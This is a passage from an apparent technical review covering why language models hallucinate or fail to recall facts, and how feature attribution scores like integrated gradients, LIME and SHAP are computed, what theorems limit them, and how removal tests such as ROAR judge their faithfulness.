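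Miao and Kearns then deliberately made models less calibrated by repeating a small part of the training data. For T5-Small, a small language model, repeating 5 per cent of the examples ten times towards the end of training cut hallucination by about 40 per cent. Accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same, although it would have kept improving without the repetition. With two GPT-2 models, however, late repetition increased hallucination, and early repetition reduced it by only 8 to 10 per cent. So the trade-off between calibration and hallucination is real, but repetition is not a general cure. Miao and Kearns also warn that a model may bring up the repeated facts too often.

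Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that giving up calibration is not enough to stop a model from hallucinating. They use an earlier version of the theory, by Kalai and Vempala, in which the model produces statements without a prompt. They define innovation as the probability that a model gives to statements outside its training data. Any hallucination requires some innovation, since all the training data are true by assumption. Das and Srivastava prove that, with high probability, a model that innovates also hallucinates, even if it is badly calibrated. One of the earlier bounds became weaker as the training data grew, which left open the possibility that enough data would solve the problem. Das and Srivastava remove that dependence on size, so more data does not help by itself.

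Their proof assumes that true statements are rare among all possible ones and that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. These assumptions are reasonable for birthdays but not for arithmetic, where a model that has never seen the sum 17 + 38 can still get 55 because addition follows a rule. The theory therefore applies to arbitrary facts, and Kalai and colleagues list other causes of error separately. DeepSeek-V3, for example, repeatedly miscounted the letter D in "DEEPSEEK", though not because it was missing a fact. R1, a reasoning model from the same developer, counted correctly by spelling the word out.

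A more important limitation in practice is that the bound covers only errors about facts missing from the training data, but models also give wrong answers about facts the data contain.

### Absent, not learned, or not recalled

A model may answer a factual question wrongly for three reasons: the fact was not in the training data, the fact was there but the model did not learn it, or the model learned it but cannot recall it when the question is asked in a particular way. An accuracy score does not distinguish these causes, though they require different fixes.

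Testing a model before and after it trains on new text shows what it learned from that text. In *ContinuousBench* (2026), a model with 4 billion parameters correctly answered 1 per cent of questions about invented facts before training and 96 per cent afterwards. On questions about real news, its accuracy rose from 14 to 70 per cent. The training text also contained the answers to the remaining 30 per cent, so missing information cannot explain those errors. The model did better on news facts that were supported by more documents.

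Wei and colleagues wrote biographies of invented people, such as a Dora Sloan born in Phoenix, Arizona, and inserted each one into the training text between 0 and 256 times. The same number of copies left a weaker trace in 500 billion tokens than in 100 billion, so the effect depended on how frequent a biography was relative to the rest of the data. When biographies appeared only in the first quarter of training, the model learned them but had forgotten them by the end, so a fact's presence in the training data doesn't guarantee that the finished model can recall it.

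Tests on the same biographies showed failures of recall. With the rest of a biography in the prompt, the larger model supplied missing details almost perfectly after training on 16 copies. Given only the person's name, the same model did significantly worse on the same facts. When the biographies were repeated many times, a model trained on differently worded versions of each one was better at answering from the name alone. The earlier studies summarised in *Facts in Stats* (2025) also found that varied wording markedly improves recall, and that a model gradually loses what it gains from one exposure unless it sees the fact again.

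In experiments with inserted facts, a model that has read about an invented drug and the invented disease it cures might name that disease whenever a question mentions a cure. To check for this, *The Future of Facts* (2026) also asks what penicillin cures and counts any answer except the invented disease as correct. Performance on these control questions hardly changed during training, so the models had learned specific facts.

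The best evidence for commercial models comes from *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* by Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026). They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and, for each one, gave every model the article's text up to the point where the fact appears. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could usually supply it, either by continuing the text or by answering a question placed after it. They counted it as known only if the model could also answer four questions without that text, two in each direction. For example, "Where did Oasis play their first gig?" is in one direction, and "Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?" is in the other.

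Frontier models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95 to 98 per cent of the facts, yet they failed to recall 26 to 34 per cent directly, and 11 to 12 per cent even when they could reason before answering. Recall was worst for rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5 per cent of the facts from the least-visited pages and 99.5 per cent of those from the most-visited ones, but it could directly recall only 63 per cent of the rare facts it had encoded, compared with 85 per cent of the popular ones. Nearly all models also did worse on reversed questions, but only when they had to produce the answer themselves. The difficulty disappeared in multiple-choice form, so the models had encoded the connection in both directions.

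Part of this gap comes from the definitions, because a model needs to pass one of two tasks to have encoded a fact and all four to know it. But even on questions in the original direction alone, GPT-5 recalled only 83 per cent of the facts it had encoded. When a commercial model has not encoded a fact, nobody outside the company can tell whether the fact was missing from the training data or the model failed to learn it. Wikipedia is also a favourable case, and a family's records or a small firm's accounts would probably produce many more gaps.

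These results limit what the singleton bound can explain. A model should decline to give a birthday that appears nowhere in its training data, since more reasoning won't produce the date, but if it declines when it has encoded the fact, it withholds an answer it might have recalled. In models built for reasoning, thinking before answering recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the encoded facts that they had missed, but no more than 20 per cent of those they had not encoded. When a current frontier model gets a well-documented fact wrong, it is therefore more likely that the model failed to recall the fact than that the fact was missing from the training data.

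### When the data are false

Better learning makes a model's answers less accurate when the training data are wrong. Suppose the data contain a thousand statements that people use only a tenth of their brains, and ten corrections. A model that repeats the claim gives a false answer that is faithful to the data, and so not an extrinsic hallucination. Because repetition strengthens learning, a model may learn a popular false claim more easily than a little-known fact.

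TruthfulQA, a 2022 test by Lin and colleagues, is known for showing that models absorb such misconceptions. Many surveys list it as a hallucination test, but Bang and colleagues object that it measures factual correctness. They are right under their definition of hallucination, because a model can fail the test by following its training data closely. They also report that some of the test's official answers are wrong and that its questions now appear in training data.

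The theory does not cover errors that a model copies from its training data. Kalai and colleagues assume for their theorem that the data is true, and they mention copied falsehoods as a separate problem. In the setting that Das and Srivastava use, a fact is anything that the source of the data might state, so for a model trained on Wikipedia, every mistake in Wikipedia counts as a fact.

Invented facts inserted into training data show clearly that an answer can match the data without being true. Dora Sloan does not exist, but a model that gives her birthplace as Phoenix is reproducing its training data correctly. The 96 per cent score in *ContinuousBench* is also for repeating invented facts.

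Experimenters can also put contradictions in the training data deliberately. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) trained a model on biographies of 2,000 invented people and added a second biography for 1,000 of them that changed details such as the university or the employer. The experimenters treat the first version as the truth. But the training data support both versions, so an answer would be an extrinsic hallucination only if it matched neither, such as by naming a third university. Bang and colleagues note that contradictory data can also lead to extrinsic hallucination, when a model produces something that matches no part of the data.

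The remedies for guessing do not help much against a well-learned falsehood. A model trained on many repetitions of the claim about brains will probably repeat it with confidence, so neither a confidence target nor repeated sampling will catch the error. Developers have to correct the data, supply a better source with the question, or train the model further. Kalai and colleagues note that further training does reduce some common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. The model's answers become more truthful because they are less faithful to the original training text.

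## How feature scores are computed and what they can prove

Even when a prediction agrees with its input and its training data, we may not know how the model arrived at it. A common way to try to find out is feature attribution, which scores each feature's part in a prediction. The best-known methods are the gradient, integrated gradients, LIME and Shapley values. They compute different things, and readers can easily infer more from a score than the computation supports.

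A model with one feature is enough to show this. Let f(x) = 4x(1 − x), with x between 0 and 1. The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 0.5, then falls to 0 at x = 1. Suppose we want to explain the prediction at x = 0.75, where the output also happens to be 0.75.

### What each method computes

The gradient is the slope of the output as one feature changes and the others stay fixed:

φᵢ(x) = ∂f(x)/∂xᵢ

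Computing the slope requires only the model and the input. In the example the slope is 4 − 8x, which is −2 at x = 0.75, so a tiny increase in x lowers the output by about twice as much. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) applied the idea to images in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. The size of the slope at each pixel gives a saliency map, which highlights the pixels the output is most sensitive to.

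A feature's gradient can be zero even when the feature accounts for the entire change in the output. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, describe a small network whose output rises from 0 to 1 as its input x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, although raising x from 0 to 2 changes the output from 0 to 1.

Their own method, integrated gradients, compares the input x with a baseline x′, such as a black image. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input, averages the slopes it meets on the way, and multiplies the average by the distance the feature has travelled:

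φᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the flat network, the slope is 1 from 0 to 1 and 0 from 1 to 2. The average is 0.5, so the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1, the full change in the output. For 4x(1 − x) with a baseline of 0, the slope falls steadily from 4 at the baseline to −2 at 0.75. Its average is 1, so the score is +0.75. In practice, a program approximates the integral with 20 to 300 gradient calculations.

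LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, does not need slopes, only the ability to run the model many times. It fits a surrogate to the model's behaviour near one input. To explain the label on a film review, it makes thousands of copies with random words deleted, runs the model on each, and fits a linear formula that predicts the output from the words that remain. The fit minimises

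Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

where z is an altered copy, z′ lists which words it still contains, f(z) is the model's output and g(z′) is the formula's. The weight π(z) shrinks as the copy becomes less like the original. The score of "awesome" is its coefficient, roughly the amount its presence adds to the output among similar texts. The user also limits how many words the formula may contain, so that people can read it.

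For images, LIME greys out patches instead of deleting words. Ribeiro and colleagues note that this cannot explain a model that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro", because no single patch creates the tone. They also note that a linear formula may fit badly if the model is highly nonlinear even close to the input. But users can measure the error of the fit and report it with the scores.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among the players who earned it. Start with every feature absent, add the features one at a time, and record how much each addition changes the output. The amounts depend on the order, so a feature's Shapley value is its average over all orders. With d features, this is the same as

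φᵢ(x) = Σ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)!/d! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. The term v(S) is the model's average output when the features in S keep their values from the input and the rest take values from the baseline. (How to fill in the absent features is a dispute of its own, and it matters when features are correlated.)

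Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, named their version SHAP and proved that it is the only additive method with three properties: the scores add up to the output, an absent feature gets zero, and a feature's score does not fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination. The theorem assumes a rule for absent features and does not show which rule is right.

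The number of sets doubles with each added feature and passes a billion at 30 features. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that the exact calculation is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm is fast for every model. For many models, software therefore estimates the values from a sample of sets.

### Completeness and linearity

A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the output for the input and the output for the baseline:

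φ₁(x) + … + φ_d(x) = f(x) − f(x′)

If the baseline is a set of inputs, the model's average output on them replaces f(x′). A method is linear if the scores for a·f + b·g are a times the scores for f plus b times the scores for g. Integrated gradients and Shapley values are both complete and linear. The gradient is linear but not complete. LIME is not complete in general, and it is linear only if it reuses the same altered copies and keeps every feature in its formula.

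Completeness is useful when the predicted number itself matters. Sundararajan and colleagues mention a model that estimates insurance premiums, where a customer might want every pound of the difference accounted for. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), add that completeness gives meaning to the size and sign of a score. Linearity is also attractive because it means that if two models' outputs are averaged, the explanation of the result is the average of their explanations.

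The properties do not determine how to share credit between features. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a model that outputs the smaller of two numbers. Both numbers are 0 in the baseline, and they are 1 and 3 in the input, so the output rises from 0 to 1. On the straight path from baseline to input, the first number is always the smaller one, so integrated gradients give it the whole point. Shapley values give each number half a point, because whichever number changes second produces the entire rise. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective.

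Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) prove in *Feature Attribution from First Principles* that when a model uses only one feature, any method that is complete and gives zero to the features the model ignores must give that one feature the whole difference, f(x) − f(x′). All such methods therefore give the same scores in the example.

### One prediction, several scores

| Method | Score at x = 0.75 | What the number means |
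|---|---|---|
| Gradient | −2 | Slope of the output at 0.75 |
| Integrated gradients or Shapley value, baseline 0 | +0.75 | Output at 0.75 minus output at 0 |
| Integrated gradients or Shapley value, baseline 0.5 | −0.25 | Output at 0.75 minus output at 0.5 |
| LIME, switching x between 0.75 and 0 | +0.75 | Effect of having x present |
| LIME, sampling evenly just above and below 0.75 | about −2 | Slope of the best straight line near 0.75 |

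All of these numbers are correct, but raising x from 0.75 to 0.80 lowers the output from 0.75 to 0.64, even though someone who sees a score of +0.75 might expect the output to rise further. At x = 1, a complete method with baseline 0 gives a score of 0 because the output is the same at both ends. Yet the slope there is −4, so the output is more sensitive to x than at 0.75.

Methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (Koenen and Wright, 2024) attributes most such disagreement to differences in what the methods measure. Koenen and Wright trained a network on synthetic data in which one feature,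 with an average value of 2, simply added its own value to the target. The gradient was close to 1 for every input, which is the correct slope. The feature's average contribution is 2 when measured from a baseline of zero but 0 when measured from the feature's own mean, so a feature can look important under one baseline and irrelevant under another.

### The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that the scores of complete and linear methods can fail to allow even a good guess about what the model does near the input.

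They frame this as a hypothesis test. Suppose a user wants to know whether raising x from 0.75 to 0.80 would lower the model's output. The two hypotheses are that it would and that it would not. A test is any rule, possibly randomized, that uses the scores to choose between these hypotheses. Its sensitivity is the probability that it reports a fall when there is one, and its specificity is the probability that it reports no fall when there is none. Each probability is for the model on which the test does worst.

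A user who ignores the scores and reports a fall 30 per cent of the time has a sensitivity of 30 per cent and a specificity of 70 per cent. Any other rate of guessing also gives a total of 100 per cent. The theorem states that no rule based on the scores of a complete and linear method can exceed this total:

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

The argument assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough that a model's behaviour near the input does not determine its behaviour further away. Piecewise linear functions with enough pieces meet this condition, and neural networks meet it easily. The argument also assumes that the baseline lies at least partly outside the neighbourhood being asked about.

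Two models, f(x) = 4x(1 − x) and g(x) = x, show how the proof works. Both output 0 at the baseline and 0.75 at x = 0.75, so a complete method gives both a score of +0.75. But when x rises to 0.80, f falls to 0.64 and g rises to 0.80. A rule that uses only the score must treat the two models alike. If it predicts a fall with probability p, it is right about f with probability p and about g with probability 1 − p. Its sensitivity is therefore at most p and its specificity at most 1 − p, so the two sum to at most 1. Knowing the output as well would not help, because it is also the same for both models.

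The same construction works for any other score and any other local question. The curve can have any shape near the input, provided it bends on the way to the baseline so that the difference between the two outputs equals the required score. For several features, the construction uses models that add together one function per feature. By linearity, the model's scores are the sums of these functions' scores. If features that a function ignores get a score of zero, each feature's score is the change in its own function between baseline and input, so one can bend each function separately. Two models can therefore have identical scores for every feature and opposite local behaviour.

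Bilodeau and colleagues apply the result to several practical tasks, including detecting whether a model relies on a spurious feature, such as a hospital's logo on an X-ray, and recourse, which means telling people what to change to get a different decision, such as approval for a loan. They also ran experiments on eight datasets, so their case does not depend only on functions invented for a proof. They conclude that once a task is defined concretely, running the model repeatedly can do better than many more complex attribution methods. Eight datasets are too few to establish how often scores mislead people across all the models in use, and the theorem does not estimate this either.

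### Where the theorem does not apply

The worst case may be rare. Suppose that, in nearly all the models a bank trains, a higher income never lowers the predicted chance of repayment. A positive score for an above-average income would then usually be a good guide to what a further rise would do. But the bank would be relying on what it knows about its models, and it could not identify an exception from the score alone.

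Linear models avoid this problem because their slope is the same everywhere. For f(x) = wx + b, a complete score is w(x − x′), and dividing it by x − x′ gives the slope w. A nearby baseline can also help. If the baseline in the example were 0.80 instead of 0, the score at 0.75 would be 0.75 − 0.64 = +0.11, which is the answer to the user's question with the sign reversed. This suggests choosing the baseline to fit the question, although a different question would need a different baseline.

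The gradient measures how the output responds to infinitely small changes in the input. It distinguishes the two models in the proof, whose slopes are −2 and 1, but it is less reliable for larger changes. For example, adding a very narrow wiggle to the straight line g could make its slope −2 at 0.75 while barely changing its outputs.

The most direct way to answer a clearly defined question is to run the model. One run at x = 0.80 answers the question about the fall. To estimate how often a random change within some range lowers the output, a user can try a thousand such changes, which gives a standard error of at most 1.6 percentage points. More demanding questions need further assumptions. For example, no finite number of runs can prove that an arbitrary function never falls between the tested points. Running the model also requires access to it, which an applicant who receives only a letter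 with scores doesn't have.

Feature scores can divide a model's output accurately, and so represent the model correctly, without showing how the output would respond to small changes. A score of +0.75 correctly measures a difference from the baseline, but it is not a forecast. Defenders of feature scores can therefore reply that the theorem tests them on something they were never meant to do. This reply holds for faithfulness, but it is a weaker defence of how people use the scores. In one case from *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025), a doctor reads a patient's SHAP scores as a guide to what would happen if somebody acted on the highlighted feature.

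The theorem limits what people can infer from the scores of a method that satisfies both completeness and linearity. Integrated gradients is one such method. Some descriptions overstate the theorem. Sarpong and Commey present it as proof that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, and Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) write in *The Attribution Impossibility* that completeness and linearity cannot coexist.

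### How background knowledge makes a score informative

Günther and colleagues generalise the problem to other kinds of explanation. They start with the models that the user considers possible and keep those that make the observed prediction. An explanation is informative if it narrows this group enough to exclude some pattern of predictions on other inputs. An explanation that merely repeats the prediction is faithful but excludes nothing. Gradients are uninformative if any differentiable function is possible, and SHAP is uninformative if the model could be a decision tree (a series of yes-or-no questions about an input's features) of any depth.

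The result for SHAP is more surprising because its scores depend on the model's behaviour far from the input. Apart from the model's overall average, the scores depend only on points that share at least one feature value with the input. A deep enough tree can give any predictions to any finite set of points that share none, using regions small enough to avoid all the points that do share one. The result holds even for models that add together one function per feature, where SHAP reports exactly each function's value minus its average. Collecting more explanations does not help, as long as their number is finite.

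Feature scores can be informative if the user also knows certain limits on the model. Suppose the user knows that the slope of f changes by at most 8 for each unit of x, which is true of 4x(1 − x). If the slope is −2 at x = 0.75, raising x to 0.80 must lower the output by between 0.09 and 0.11. For 4x(1 − x), the actual fall is 0.11. Without such a bound, the output could rise despite the slope of −2. Günther and colleagues prove more generally that gradients are informative if both the slope and its rate of change have known bounds, and that SHAP is informative for trees of limited depth. They suggest giving people these limits along with the scores.

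How much a user would gain is less clear. A tree with a depth of 20 can have more than a million end points, and the proof for limited depth uses a sample large enough to cover them all. An explanation could therefore count as informative by this standard and still have almost no practical use. The negative results also use a strict standard, since they require the user to rule out possibilities with certainty. Günther and colleagues leave open what a user could conclude with high probability, which is closer to how people reason from evidence.

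### Changing the axioms or combining many scores

Taimeskhanov and Garreau respond to the difficulties by giving up completeness. They show that, for smooth models, any linear and complete method that ignores unused features gives the gradient times the distance from the baseline, plus a remainder that depends on the model's curvature. The axioms therefore leave less choice than the variety of methods suggests. They instead decide first how to score very simple models, which output 1 inside a box and 0 outside it, and then build up the scores for other models by addition.

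Much depends on the scores chosen for the boxes. In the paper's introductory example with two features, the first feature's score is the model's output averaged over all values of the second. For a model that computes 4x(1 − x) from the first feature and ignores the second, the first feature again scores 0.75, which is no better a guide to what happens at 0.80. The ignored feature scores 2/3, the model's average output. Dropping completeness does not by itself produce scores that predict local behaviour, though it may still be reasonable.

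Averages over a whole dataset can support a firmer conclusion. Practitioners often average the absolute SHAP values of each feature and discard the features with small averages. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) shows that a model may still depend on such a feature, even if its SHAP value is zero for every input in the data. This can happen because SHAP also runs the model on combinations of values that never occur together, and the model's outputs there can cancel the feature's real effect. If each column of the data is shuffled independently and the average is taken over the shuffled rows, a feature with a small average can be safely discarded. This does not contradict the result about finite numbers of explanations, since it concerns an average over an entire distribution.

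Scores that are correct for one model can also be wrong for another trained on the same data. When two features are strongly correlated, such as a borrower's income and debt-to-income ratio, two training runs may produce equally accurate models that rely on different features of the pair. Caraker and colleagues prove that no ranking of such features can be faithful to each model, stable across training runs and free of ties. They found this instability in 68 per cent of the 77 public datasets they examined. They recommend averaging the scores from at least 25 models and accepting ties. The averages are a more stable description of what the training procedure tends to produce, but they no longer explain the particular model used to reject a loan application.

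Feature scores can still help find problems. Günther and colleagues regard them as helpful heuristics for exploring data and debugging code, where an occasional false lead does little harm. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a classifier that separated messages about atheism from messages about Christianity with 94 per cent accuracy. The highest-scoring words in one message included "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. They then found "Posting" in 22 per cent of the messages in the training data, and 99 per cent of those were labelled as atheism. The scores led them to check the word, and the count confirmed that the model could have used it as a shortcut.

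## Testing feature scores by removing features

If a model labelled a film review positive because of the word "awesome", deleting that word should change the output. Removal tests delete or replace features, run the model again and check whether the output changes as the explanation implies. Researchers score the results in several ways, which can lead to opposite conclusions about whether the same explanation is faithful.

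### Three tests and the claims they check

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, compare three common tests. Let f(x) be the probability that a classifier gives to its predicted class for the input x, and let R be the set of features that an explanation selects. If the explanation consists of scores, R usually contains the few features with the highest scores. DeYoung and colleagues proposed sufficiency and comprehensiveness in 2020:

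sufficiency(R) = f(x) − f(x with only R kept)

comprehensiveness(R) = f(x) − f(x with R removed)

Sufficiency tests whether the selected features are enough to support the prediction. A small value is good because it means the output hardly falls when all other features are removed. Comprehensiveness tests whether the prediction depends on the selected features. A large value is good because it means the output falls substantially when those features are removed.

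Infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues proposed in 2019, uses the scores themselves:

infidelity(φ) = E[(φ₁I₁ + … + φ_dI_d − [f(x) − f(x − I)])²]

Here I is a change subtracted from the input, and E is the average over a chosen distribution of changes. The scores are meant to predict how far the output will fall. Infidelity is the average squared error of that prediction, so lower is better.

Suppose a model has three features and outputs 1.0 when all are present. One explanation selects feature 1 and another selects feature 2.

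| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Output with only this feature | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Sufficiency (lower is better) | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Output without this feature | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Feature 1 ranks first on sufficiency because it has the most effect by itself, but the other two features almost make up for its removal. Feature 2 ranks first on comprehensiveness because it is harder to replace, even though it has little effect by itself.

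Infidelity can disagree with both sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Suppose the test removes either feature 1 or feature 2, each half of the time. Scores of 0.1 and 0.4 match the two drops, so their infidelity is 0, although they rank feature 2 first and therefore do worse on sufficiency. Scores of 0 and 1 also rank feature 2 first, but their infidelity is 0.185 because they are far from the real drops. Scores of 0.2 and 0.1 have a lower infidelity, 0.05, even though they rank feature 1 first and therefore do worse on comprehensiveness.

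Shanklin and colleagues prove that these conflicts are possible with a four-feature model and three explanations, each of which does best on a different test. The model's output never falls when a feature is added, so the conflict can arise in an ordinary model, but only if its features interact. If a model's output is a sum of one amount per feature, each feature contributes the same amount whichever other features are present, and the same features matter most on all three tests.

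Some tests are too easy to be useful. Sarpong and Commey point out that one test checks only for completeness, so integrated gradients and other complete methods pass it trivially.

### Damaged inputs and redundant features

When an image classifier's accuracy falls after most of a photograph's pixels are greyed out, the cause may be the loss of important pixels or the classifier's unfamiliarity with such pictures. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) tested this in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and the accuracy of a trained network fell from 76.68 per cent to 0.5 per cent. A new network trained on the altered photographs reached 63.53 per cent. The remaining pixels therefore still held enough information to classify most of the photographs, and most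 of the original fall was due to the unfamiliar inputs.

The result also depends on what replaces the missing features. *Back to the Baseline* discusses an earlier comparison of six attribution methods, in which the ranking of the methods changed with the replacement value. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) itself calls the usual deletion and insertion tests unreliable in their current state. (Insertion tests start from a blurred or empty input and restore the highest-scoring features first.)

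Two models can respond differently even when removed features are replaced in the same way. *Robust Infidelity* (2023) examined eight language models on four tasks and found that models with comparable accuracy can get very different faithfulness scores. Some tests mask words until the predicted class changes. If a model assigns a fully masked text the same class as the original, its prediction may never change, in which case the explanation gets the maximum penalty however good it is.

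Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, tested LIME, SHAP and a method that removes one feature at a time, using 32 datasets. They conclude that dataset complexity and feature distribution seem to affect the explanations' quality scores more than whether the models predict correctly. One of their two faithfulness tests came from software designed for images, so they had to reformat each table row as if its columns were pixels. A faithfulness score of this kind means little on its own and is most safely used to compare explanations of the same model on the same data, with the same replacement values.

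Removal has another fault that would remain even if every altered input were normal. Suppose a model outputs 1 if feature 1 or feature 2 is active, and 0 otherwise, and both are active. Removing either one leaves the output at 1, so each has a comprehensiveness of 0, the same as a feature that the model ignores. Sufficiency gives each a perfect score, since either one alone keeps the output at 1. Only removing both, which changes the output to 0, reveals that the prediction depends on the pair.

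Infidelity can favour a plainly false explanation of this model. If the test removes one feature at a time, scores of 0 and 0 predict the outcome exactly, while the more sensible scores of 0.5 and 0.5 have an infidelity of 0.25. If the test removes both features together a third of the time and one feature otherwise, the equal scores do better, with an infidelity of 0.17 against 0.33 for the all-zero scores. Redundant features are common in practice. A reviewer who calls a film "awesome" will usually praise it in other words too, and neighbouring pixels in a photograph are often nearly the same colour.

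Removal tests can also favor explanations that give high scores to suppressor variables, because the model uses these variables to cancel noise even though they are unrelated to the target.

### Retraining on the damaged data

Hooker and colleagues designed a test called ROAR ("remove and retrain") to deal with unfamiliar inputs. They first score every pixel of every training and test image with the method under examination, then replace the highest-scoring pixels, for example the top 30 per cent, with the average colour. They train new networks from scratch on the altered training images and measure their accuracy on the altered test images. If the highest-scoring pixels were the informative ones, accuracy should fall sharply, and by more than it does when pixels are ranked at random.

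The first experiment used artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative. The features were deliberately ranked in the worst possible order, with the four informative ones last. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as features were removed, which made the bad ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy did not fall until 75 per cent of the features were gone and the informative ones started to be removed.

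On three large collections of photographs, gradients and integrated gradients did no better than the random ranking. Two methods, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, clearly beat it. Both compute scores for 15 slightly noisy copies of an image. SmoothGrad-Squared then averages the squares of the scores, and VarGrad takes their variance. Plain averaging did worse than a single set of scores, so repetition alone did not help.

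ROAR never tests the model that produced the explanation. Hooker and colleagues argue that if accuracy drops after retraining, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model as well. This is reasonable for an average over many images, but one network can ignore a useful pixel that another learns to use. *GANMEX* (2020) therefore describes ROAR as more of an indicator of how well a method identifies the key features of a dataset. A good ROAR score does not show that a method correctly explains a particular model's individual decision, such as why it rejected an applicant.

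Removing one of several redundant features may still have little effect on accuracy, because new networks can learn to use whichever copy remains. Hooker and colleagues measure accuracy at several levels of removal and look for a sudden fall, which would suggest that the last copy is gone. This can show that some features were redundant, but not which of them the original model used.

ROAR also favours blurry explanations. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports that smoothing its own method's score maps raised the method's ROAR result to the level of two rivals with naturally smooth maps. Smoothing adds no information about the model, so the improvement must come from the test. This is probably because a network can infer a scattered missing pixel from its neighbours but cannot infer a whole missing patch. *On Pitfalls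 of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that the bias is persistent and also occurs in a related test called ROAD.

The test also takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues compared 18 sets of scores at five levels of removal on three image collections, and trained five networks for each combination, for a total of 1,350 networks. Training that many large language models would be infeasible.

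### Models that accept incomplete inputs

Developers can avoid the problem by training the model to handle missing features. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) does this while adapting a language model to a task. Half of the examples in each training batch have anywhere from none to all of their words masked, and the other half are left complete. Because the model has been trained on masked text, a removal test can use the same model that makes the predictions.

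To check the result, the paper masked every word, leaving only the text's length. Models trained in the ordinary way did worse than always predicting the most common class, which shows that the masked input had distorted their predictions. Models trained on masked text did not have this problem, but they needed up to about twice as many passes through the training data, and training was unstable on two of the tasks.

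This check works for a fully masked text because there is a sensible standard for how accurate a model should be on it. No such standard is known for a text with, say, 40 per cent of its words missing, so, as the paper acknowledges, it is hard to confirm that partly masked texts are familiar in the required sense. Auditors also cannot use the approach if they receive a finished model and cannot retrain it. And if a model outputs 1 whenever either of two words is present, masking one of them in a text that contains both still does not change the output, however familiar masked text may be.

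*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) includes the same requirement in its definition of faithfulness. Scores are faithful if they predict the effects of a chosen family of changes within a stated tolerance, and if the model's training covered inputs changed in that way. By this standard, removal tests on ordinary models are invalid. But someone has to choose the family of changes and the tolerance, and in the example with two redundant features, adding one more change to the test reversed the result.

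### Unreliable instruments or different claims

These problems have led some researchers to give up on the tests. Shanklin and colleagues quote Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, who concluded in 2025 that some of the metrics "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios". Others question whether faithfulness is a sensible goal, at least for networks that process graphs. Lyu and colleagues write that results from different studies are often incompatible.

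Shanklin and colleagues argue that "accurately represents the model's behaviour" is an incomplete requirement, because a list of scores or words has no single definite meaning. The explanation "feature 1" could mean that the prediction depends on feature 1 or that feature 1 is enough for it. A set of scores could be a forecast of changes in the output, a ranking, or just a way to pick the top few features. Shanklin and colleagues therefore think that much of the disagreement between metrics is not measurement error that better metrics would remove.

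To show where the tests differ, they write each one in the same form:

faithfulness = A[ℓ(ω)], with ω drawn from ν

The symbol ν specifies which altered inputs the test compares with the original. The rule ℓ assigns a mark to the model's behaviour in each comparison, and so expresses the explanation's claim. The function A combines the marks, usually by averaging them. Eight existing tests fit this form exactly. For example, comprehensiveness removes the selected features and rewards a fall in the output, while sufficiency removes all the others and rewards an output that stays high. Infidelity penalises feature scores that are twice as large as the real drops in output, but faithfulness correlation gives them full marks because it measures only whether the scores and the drops rise and fall together.

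The three-feature example supports this argument. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness rank different features highest, even though the example's outputs are exact and nothing in it depends on damaged inputs. More careful measurement would not make the two measures agree, because feature 1 is the most useful by itself and feature 2 is the hardest to do without.

But some of the disagreement is measurement error. When a model's accuracy falls to 0.5 per cent on pictures that a new network can still mostly label correctly, the test is not measuring what anyone meant by importance. Shanklin and colleagues allow for this, accepting that the choice of replacement values may be part of the claim in one setting and a technical matter in another. Their framework covers only tests that compare a fixed model's outputs, so it leaves out ROAR. It would not satisfy someone who thinks that a faithful explanation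 must match the computation inside the model.

If several tests are legitimate, a company could also run them all and publish only the one that its explanations pass. Shanklin and colleagues want developers to justify their choice of claim, comparisons and aggregation by how the explanation will be used, and to report that justification with the result. This helps only if the setting is specific enough to rule out some choices, so they try it on a case where legal requirements apply.

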